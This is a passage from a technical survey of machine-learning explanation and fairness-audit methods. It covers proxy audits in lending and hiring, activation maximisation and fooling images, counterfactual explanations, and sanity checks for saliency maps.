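$$\text{BER} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{guess} \neq k \mid \text{group } k)$$

With two groups, guessing "white" every time has a balanced error rate of 0.5, because the guess is right for every white applicant and wrong for everyone else. Race is fully removed when no function can predict it with a lower balanced error rate.

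Feldman and colleagues linked this measure to the 80% rule used in US employment practice. If a selection process accepts a fraction $\beta$ of the protected group and breaks the rule, someone can predict group membership with a balanced error rate of at most $1/2 - \beta/8$. For $\beta = 0.4$, the limit is 0.45. If the best possible predictor has an error above 0.45, no process that accepts 40% of the group can break the rule. The guarantee fails if the auditor uses a weaker predictor.

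To make an attribute unpredictable, the method gives each feature the same distribution in every group. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores, which average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 have the same rank within their groups, so both receive the score halfway between, 625. In general, a value $w$ in group $x$ becomes

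$$\bar{w} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(w)), \qquad F_A^{-1}(u) = \text{median}_x\, F_x^{-1}(u)$$

where $F_x(w)$ is the rank of $w$ within its group, as a fraction, and $F_x^{-1}(u)$ is the value at rank $u$. The new scores follow the "median distribution" $A$. No other common distribution requires less total movement, counting both how many values move and how far. People also keep their order within their own group, which random replacement would destroy.

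Categories such as occupations have no order, so Adler and colleagues take the median share of each category across the groups and reassign as few records as possible to give every group those shares. If the attribute to remove is a number, such as age, they first divide it into bands to form the groups.

They also remove attributes gradually, from 0 (the original data) to 1 (full removal) in steps of 0.1. At 0.5 the man's score of 500 would become 562.5, halfway to 625. They call the method gradient feature auditing, where "gradient" refers to these gradual steps, not to derivatives.

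The indirect influence of attribute $i$ is the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{II}(i) = \text{acc}(X) - \text{acc}(X \text{ with } i \text{ removed}), \qquad \text{acc}(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(X_j) = y_j]$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the share of the $n$ records for which the prediction $f(X_j)$ matches the true label $y_j$. The paper's sample formula instead counts the mismatches, which gives the error rate. The method does not retrain the model, so it works even when the auditor can only query the model.

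In the running example, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with independent fair inputs, suppose a third attribute $z$ always equals $x_1$ but $f$ does not read it. Changing $z$ alone never changes the output, so its direct influence is 0. Removing $z$ means making 0 and 1 equally common in $x_1$ for each value of $z$, which changes $x_1$ in half the records. If the procedure picks those records at random, the output changes in the half of them where $x_2$ is 0, so the indirect influence of $z$ is 1/4.

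Accuracy is an unreliable measure of a feature's influence when the model is poor, because removing the feature may correct some errors while causing others. On credit data for 1,000 people in Germany, ranking features by accuracy gave an order that looked arbitrary. Adler and colleagues therefore also measured consistency, which compares the model's predictions on the changed data with its predictions on the original data instead of the true labels. Consistency starts at 100%, and on the German data it fell smoothly. Credit amount, the status of the applicant's current account and the number of existing credits ranked highest for all three models they tested.

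### Copies and near-copies

Adler and colleagues tried the audit on data with a known answer. They numbered 6,000 records and put the first half in one class and the second in the other. Feature A was the record's number, B was twice A and C was the negative of A, so the other two can be calculated from any one of them. They also added a random feature and a constant one. A decision tree trained on these data split only on A. They also trained a support vector machine, which can weigh several features together.

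For comparison, they used the direct audit from *A Peek Into the Black Box* (Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues, 2014), which randomises features and counts how many predictions stay the same. That audit can also find groups of features that a classifier uses in combination. In the table, a lower score means more influence.

| Model and audit | A | B | C | Random | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
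| Tree, direct audit | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tree, indirect audit | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine, direct audit | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine, indirect audit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

Both audits of the tree are correct. Changing B has no effect on the tree's output, but removing all information about B means removing A as well. The support vector machine shows a weakness of direct audits, because randomising one copy leaves the other two in place and most predictions stay the same. The indirect audit disturbs all three copies, and the model's accuracy falls to chance.

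The tree does not use the random feature, yet the indirect audit gives it a score of 0.96. Adler and colleagues point out that the random number identifies each row, so a model could in principle use it to learn the classes. Chance differences between bands of the random number could also explain the score. Either way, small indirect influence scores are not very reliable.

The US census data records education twice, once as a category and once as a number. For a decision tree that predicted income, both versions had a consistency of 0.65 in the indirect audit, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 in the direct audit. Sex and race both scored 1.0 in the direct audit, which means it found no influence, but they scored 0.87 and 0.92 in the indirect audit.

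Proxies do not explain every difference between the audits. Capital gains scored 0.94 in the direct audit and 0.56 in the indirect one, although the other features barely predict capital gains (a correlation of about 0.2). This may be because the median gives every band of capital gains the same weight. Most people have no capital gains, so the procedure may shift their other features a long way towards those of a few investors.

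Adler and colleagues also compared their rankings with a second direct audit, which trains a decision tree to copy a model and checks which features the copy uses. The rank correlation over three data sets was 0.413, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.115 to 0.658. They describe this as a close match, which overstates the agreement. Even a close match would not be good evidence for their rankings, because an indirect audit should give different results from a direct one wherever proxies matter.

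### Features that reveal an attribute only together

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not remove all of an attribute's influence, because it adjusts one feature at a time. Suppose a form has two yes-or-no questions. Members of one group always give the same answer to both, everyone else gives two different answers, and "yes" is equally common in both groups for each question. Neither answer alone helps predict group membership, so the procedure leaves both unchanged. A model that accepts people with matching answers would accept everyone in the first group and no one else, yet the audit would show that group membership has no influence.

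Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, adjust features in a chain to remove information about a protected attribute. They adjust the first feature for the attribute, the second for the attribute and the adjusted first feature, and so on. They simulated 10,000 records in which the relationship between two features differed between two groups. Adjusting the features separately still left one group's predictions with a much longer tail of high values, while chained adjustments gave the two groups nearly the same distribution of predictions. Each adjustment needs a good statistical model, and any error in that model can leave information about the attribute in the features.

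Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, a team that included several of Adler's co-authors, trained neural networks to remove the attribute from all the features at once. An encoder compresses each record $x$ into a short code. A decoder rebuilds the record from the code and the attribute $p$, while a third network tries to guess $p$ from the code alone. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

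$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) - \beta\, \text{MSE}(p, \hat{p})$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt record, $\hat{p}$ is the third network's guess, and $\beta$ sets the weight on hiding $p$. The auditor can then change $p$, let the decoder rebuild the record with its proxies altered to fit, and pass the result to the original model. SHAP values for $p$ in this combined system measure its indirect influence, even on a single person's prediction, which Adler's method cannot do.

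Marx and colleagues tested this on a model that adds $x$ and $y$. The data also contained $2x$, $x^2$, $2y$, $y^2$ and an unrelated random feature. With a perfect encoder built by hand, every version of $x$ and $y$ had the same indirect influence and the random feature had none. With trained networks, the scores were uneven, and the random feature wrongly received some influence in some records.

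On the census data, they found substantially more influence for sex in the indirect audit than in a direct one. For some features with rare values, the third network could still partly predict the attribute, so the audit may have missed some influence. Most scores from Adler's method were close to zero on these data, while the new scores varied more. Marx and colleagues count this in favour of their method, but a wider spread doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, because nobody knows the correct scores for the census model.

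### Information that the model does not use

A model can also read features that reveal an attribute without using them to infer it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) discusses a shop whose sales records reveal which customers are pregnant. In a simplified version, each pregnant customer buys either vitamins or lotion and every other customer buys either wine or camping gear, with all four products equally common. The shop shows one advertisement to buyers of vitamins or wine and another to everyone else. Pregnant customers see each advertisement as often as other customers do, so the shop's rule does not use pregnancy.

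Adler's audit would still report an influence. To remove information about pregnancy, it would spread the four products evenly across both groups, which would change the recorded purchase of half the customers. If it chose the new products at random, half of those customers would see the other advertisement, and consistency would fall to 75%.

Datta and colleagues therefore say that a program uses a proxy only if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the output. The association has to hold in both directions, so a full purchase history does not count as a proxy merely because pregnancy can be inferred from it. Their definition also covers a shop that hides its targeting by showing baby advertisements to pregnant customers who read advertisements and to non-pregnant customers who ignore them. If half of each group reads advertisements,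 a comparison of the two groups would find no difference.

Checking whether a model computes an attribute as an intermediate result requires access to the model's code. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four natural requirements, such as treating a model that reads an attribute the same as one that first computes it from other features. An auditor without the code can remove information and measure how predictions change, but cannot always establish that the model used that information as a stand-in for the attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for insurance, where being able to predict a protected attribute from a pricing model's variables shows that proxy discrimination is possible, but not how much occurs.

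### Proxy audits in lending and hiring

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for individual features. It flags a feature if, within some range of its values, the share of people who belong to a protected group reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population and $B$ is how many times higher the odds of membership must be within that range. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and $B = 19$, the threshold is 83%. The test finds proxies that averages hide. In one simulated feature, a narrow range of values consisted of about 91% group members, yet the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

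Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method. The test does not examine the model, so it cannot show that the model uses a flagged feature as a proxy. Several features that pass individually may also reveal the group when combined.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests the hiring model by neutralising a list of known proxies in each application, running the model again and flagging any decision that changes. This takes only two runs per applicant, but it misses proxies that are not on the list. Language models can respond to such proxies too. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues raised one model's mortgage refusal rate by up to 20.6 percentage points by changing only neighbourhood data.

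Lenders often have no record of an applicant's race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false ones. In Sharma's example, the estimates assign a 90% probability to every true member of a group and 10% to everyone else. A range of values in which 95% of applicants are members then appears to have only 86%, which could be low enough to pass the test.

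Leaving an attribute out can also make a model less accurate for some groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans from a US platform whose model used neither race nor gender. The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

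The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but they conclude that doing so would break US fair lending law.

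## What input would make the model most confident of a class?

The search for an input with the highest class score needs no test point and no data set, only the model. Simonyan and colleagues described it in the same paper as their saliency map. They kept the network fixed and looked for the image that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

The first term is the class score. The second penalises pixel values of large magnitude, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They maximised the expression by gradient ascent, which computes how its value changes with each pixel, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases that value, and repeats.

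The search starts from an image of zeros. The network takes images with the average training image subtracted, so zero stands for that average, which is added back to the result. The penalty therefore keeps the search close to the average training image. The resulting pictures contain recognisable features of a class, such as a fox's ears repeated across the image.

They also tried maximising the class probability, but the class was harder to see in the results. This probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

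The running example shows how much the penalty matters. The search now maximises

$$\min(1, x_1 + x_2) - \lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

For a given sum $s = x_1 + x_2$, the penalty is smallest when the two inputs are equal, where it equals $\lambda s^2/2$. Below $s = 1$, raising $s$ increases the output at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of $\lambda s$, so with $\lambda$ at most 1 the search keeps raising $s$. Above $s = 1$, only the penalty grows. The answer for any positive $\lambda$ up to 1 is therefore (1/2, 1/2).

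But (1, 0), (1, 1) and even (1000, −500) all give the same output of 1. Only the penalty favours (1/2, 1/2), and if it measured the distance from (1, 0) instead of from zero, the answer would be (1, 0). A heavier penalty can lead to an input that the model scores poorly. With $\lambda = 2$, the answer is (1/4, 1/4), where the output is 1/2. The answer also doesn't have to resemble the data, as (1/2, 1/2) wouldn't if every record consisted of zeros and ones.

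### Confident predictions for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a search for high-confidence inputs can end up far from the training data. They mutated images at random and kept any mutation that raised a network's confidence in some class. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static but received at least 99.99% confidence for each digit.

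AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool in this way. When the search mutated each pixel separately, AlexNet's median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although the search reached 99% for 45 classes. A second version of the search evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns. With this version, the median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

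People would not recognise most of these images, but they can make some sense of many once they know the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element over and over, and deleting some copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the network relies more on local details than on an object's overall structure.

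Their main explanation is that a classifier only learns to separate classes. It divides the space of possible images into regions, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part real starfish photographs occupy. In the running example, the region with an output of 1 extends without limit, past any plausible data.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the gradient ascent method of Simonyan and colleagues, this time to maximise the class probability, and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding penalties made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence.

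Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class lowered the ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. The ImageNet network may have learned only to detect the style of the formula-based images, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made the same way into the "fooling" class.

### Making the images legible

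Feature visualisation uses the same kind of search to picture what any unit inside a network responds to. Most of the work since 2013 has gone into making the pictures easier to read. Some methods penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image during the search. Others shift, rotate or rescale it at every step, so only patterns that survive these changes can score well.

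A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives realistic pictures, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. A generator trained on dogs will draw a complete dog even if the classifier responds only to fur.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) aims to restrict the search as little as possible while still producing readable images. Its method, MACO, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at the level typical of photographs and changes only how the frequencies line up. VITAL instead searches for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the class.

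Görgün and colleagues compared four methods on ResNet-50. They checked whether the network put each image in the intended class and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, did too.

| Images | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (Fourier) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
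| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first column shows a drawback of maximising the score. The standard method and MACO both raise the score of the chosen class, but ResNet-50 usually scored some other class even higher.

In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also received better ratings than those of the other methods, and participants' own descriptions of them were closer to the true class. But VITAL starts from photographs of the class, so we should expect its images to look like the class. The images are useful for showing which properties of those photographs the network's activations preserve. This is a different question from the one the original search addressed, which used no photographs.

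Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that, with an adversarially trained network, maximising a class probability alone can produce meaningful changes to an image. The realism then comes from the classifier itself. But these networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, so the resulting images cannot be used to explain an ordinary network in actual use.

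### What a maximum leaves open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether convincing feature visualisations are reliable. They first built networks for which the method produces misleading images. To one network they added a small classifier that was 99.49% accurate at distinguishing natural photographs from the synthetic images that arise during a search. The altered unit passes on the response of, say, a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and of a donut detector when it is synthetic. The visualisation therefore shows a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in real photographs.

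The first trick, applied to the whole last layer of the image network Inception-V1, could make the visualisations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. An auditor who did not train the network therefore cannot rely on such pictures.

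Most networks contain no such trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were no more similar to those of cat photographs than the activations of photographs from unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The mismatch therefore extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. It would have been harmless if confined to the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures. VITAL would probably do better on this test, because it is designed to match the activations of photographs.

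They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function say very little about the rest of it. A version of the running example makes this easy to see. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and compare

$$f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2), \qquad g = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so a search could return the same two points for both. But at (1, 0), $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0, because $f$ reaches 1 when either input is 1 and $g$ only when both are. Someone who knows only the two extreme points can do no better at (1, 0) than guess 1/2, the midpoint.

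The theorem applies to neural networks in general, and even to functions that only increase as each input increases. It concerns guarantees, so it does not show that visualisations of real networks are usually misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images alongside the visualisations.

### The smallest change that reaches another prediction

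A search can also start from a real test point and look for the nearest input that receives a different, specified prediction. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an exam score of 34, you would have had an average predicted grade". Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

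Here $x$ is the test point, $x'$ the changed version, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. In practice, the search alternates between solving for $x'$ and raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Finding the fewest words whose removal changes a prediction is a similar problem that permits only deletion.

For the distance, they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

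where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature $k$ varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race. The table shows which input changes would have raised one Black student's prediction from −0.77 to 0, which is average.

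| Distance | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The first distance leads to a grade average that no student could have, because it counts a two-point change in grades the same as a two-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. The change of race in every row is evidence that the prediction depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that doesn't change race does not show that the prediction is independent of it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network produced their predictions.

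An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Finding one is almost the same problem as finding a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues call it a counterfactual "by a different name". The two differ in how they measure distance from the original input and in whether the new input must be a possible one. Adversarial examples usually change very many pixels by amounts too small to see, and the result lies slightly outside the space of real images. The change alters the prediction, but a person learns nothing from it about what the classifier looks for.

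### Realistic changes to photographs

To keep the changed image realistic, most recent methods use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Augustin and colleagues add noise to the original photograph, then let the diffusion model remove it. At each step they steer the image towards the target class and penalise its distance from the original.

Steering by an ordinary classifier alone did not work because it produced hardly any visible change, much like an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, adversarially trained classifier. They use its gradient, rotated where necessary to lie within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier they want to explain. A small step in that direction still raises the probability that the explained classifier assigns to the target class.

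This makes it harder to tell which classifier's features the picture shows. When the two gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, the step combines 0.87 parts of the explained classifier's direction with 0.5 parts of a perpendicular direction from the helper. When Augustin and colleagues changed images of buildings into churches and stupas for three ordinary networks, roofs and towers changed most in all three. They took this as a sign of which features are important to the networks, but all three searches used the same helper, which could also account for the agreement.

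Newer methods are mainly faster and more precise. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the changes to regions relevant to the decision and reportedly runs at more than 30 times the speed of its baseline. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines the image up to 15 times at one fixed noise level. After each refinement, a second network predicts the clean image, and the search stops once the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85.

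On portraits from the CelebA-HQ collection, FiRe changed the classifier's prediction of whether a person was smiling in 99.9% of cases, compared with 97.0% for DiME, an early diffusion method. FiRe also made fewer unintended changes to other facial attributes, scoring 1.22 on a measure of such changes, compared with 2.63 for DiME. On a smaller version of the task, FiRe produced 1,000 explanations in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. It also changed every prediction of a classifier that detected pacemakers in chest X-rays by removing the pacemaker from the image.

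The edits are neat and local partly because of the method's settings. At each step, Zeng and colleagues compute a gradient map, keep its highest-ranked pixels, and allow changes only in and around the largest connected patch of them. They set the share of pixels to keep separately for each task, at 5% for smiles and 20% for pacemakers. The method could therefore produce a single tidy edit even for a classifier that relied on scattered cues.

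*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model instead of using a separate one. Users switch named concepts on or off and see how the image changes. The method explains the built-in classifier, so it is of little use for examining an existing one.

### Is the change unique, plausible and possible?

There is rarely just one smallest change. In the running example, suppose someone at (1, 1) wants to know what input would have given an output of 1/2. With squared differences, the nearest such input is (1/4, 1/4). With absolute differences, (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and every point on the line between them are equally near, so it would be equally correct to tell the person to halve $x_1$ and reduce $x_2$ to zero, or to halve $x_2$ and reduce $x_1$ to zero.

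Photographs have the same problem. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives the example of a classifier whose prediction changes from "blond" to "not blond" if the hair is darkened or a beard is added. Adding the beard is more informative because it shows that the classifier relies on a feature unrelated to hair colour. A method that returned only the darkened hair would make the classifier look sound.

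The obvious remedy is to report several changes. Wachter and colleagues start their search from different random values and keep the different answers. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) says a varied set should help users more than a single image, but does not test this because repeated runs took too long. FiRe takes less than half a second per image, which largely removes that obstacle.

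A plausible change may still be useless to the person it concerns. The law student cannot change race, and a patient cannot reduce her number of past pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues hope that a varied set of suggested changes will include something the person can alter. They also treat features as independent, so their method can suggest a higher income without the change of job that would bring it. They defend this by arguing that an accurate causal model is very hard to build, and that people can use the explanation to check their data for errors. This is a good defence when the explanation is used to contest a decision, but someone planning what to do next needs to know which changes go together.

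### Do the generated images help people?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested counterfactual images on 240 people, who had to say which attributes mattered to a network. The network was trained on pictures of two invented animals that differ in the position of their legs. Colour and the shape of the body's blocks were also partly correlated with the type of animal. The network relied mostly on the legs. Changing leg position alone reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape.

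The network was invertible, meaning that one can calculate the exact input for any set of internal features. If $z = \varphi(x)$ are the features of image $x$ and the score is $w^\top z + b$, the counterfactual image is

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. No outside generator takes part, so the dispute over whose features the picture shows does not arise.

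Even so, people who saw these images did about as well overall as people who saw a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, though those who saw the images identified some attributes more accurately. A third group saw explanations based on automatically discovered concepts and did worse than the grid group. Sixt and colleagues designed the grid as a simple baseline that requires only the network's outputs.

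The form of a counterfactual may matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give a range of values leading to a different prediction, instead of one value. People who received ranges understood the model better than a control group did. A range shows how the model behaves over a stretch of inputs, so people don't have to guess what happens on either side of a single value.

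## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

A saliency map can cover the right object without containing any information about the model. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a bird in a photograph even though it has no access to the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for a large image network and found it strikingly similar to several of them.

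People tend to accept a saliency map that highlights the bird in a picture because it matches their own reason for calling the picture a bird, even if the network relied on the background. Nobody has the true explanation to compare a map with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the model or the input and checking whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Randomising the model

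Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the top down. They recomputed the map after each layer until no trained weights remained. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the trained network should change as its weights are replaced.

Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized. GradCAM maps also changed. GradCAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed practically the same however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, failed in the same way.

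For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the test result depends on how one compares the maps. The bird was still visible in the maps after several groups of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed attribution, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

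The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so a white digit on a black background shows up even in the map of a random network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left this multiplication out of Integrated Gradients in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). The maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onward, and their measured similarity to the original roughly halved.

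They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the weights did. Such a model receives each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the attributions of those numbers to get one score per word lets positive and negative values cancel. So a method that fails the test on photographs can still pass it on text.

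In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled training set and did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. If shuffling the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

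### Does a failed test condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failed sanity checks to the tasks used. A network with random weights may respond to the strokes of a digit because the image contains nothing else. Correct maps of the random and the trained network would then look alike, and we could learn nothing about the method from the resemblance.

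They built tasks that avoid this. In one, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A third paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On all of these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained networks differed clearly from those of random ones, and on the tasks with two objects they highlighted the object that determined the label.

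Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, its map for a broken network could still look the same as its map for a good one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a test both methods can pass may be too weak to tell which is better.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

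$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the whole factor. A method that drew fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage in this test that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

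Binder and colleagues also argue that the maps from before and after randomisation should remain somewhat similar. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a correct map leaves the lake blank both times. Some networks also have connections that carry a signal around a layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the explanations of those scores should not have changed much.

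In a test that covered parts of photographs with blurred copies of those parts, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the model's output substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. Yet it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

Everyone in this exchange agrees that an explanation must depend on the model. They disagree about how much a map should change when the model's layers are randomised, and the test sets no threshold. If randomising every layer leaves a map unchanged, that is reason to distrust the map on that task. Among methods whose maps do change, a larger change does not show that a method is better.

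### Deletion and insertion curves

The more common approach changes the input. To draw a deletion curve, one removes features in order of their supposed importance, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both curves when they introduced RISE.

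We can illustrate this by adding to the running example a third input, $x_3$, that the function $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ ignores. The test point is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The table shows the output at each step, with the area scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion area (low is good) | Output during insertion | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
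| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The middle ranking places the useless input above $x_2$. It gets the best insertion score, because $x_1$ alone restores the output, but the worst deletion score, because the output stays at 1 until both useful inputs have been removed.

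### Removing pixels and retraining

Real images pose a further difficulty because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

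Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains new networks after each removal. An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researchers then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train five networks from scratch on the altered images, and record their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

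They applied ROAR to 18 methods and variants on three large collections of photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking at any level of pixel removal on any collection, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, also failed to beat the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat it by a wide margin.

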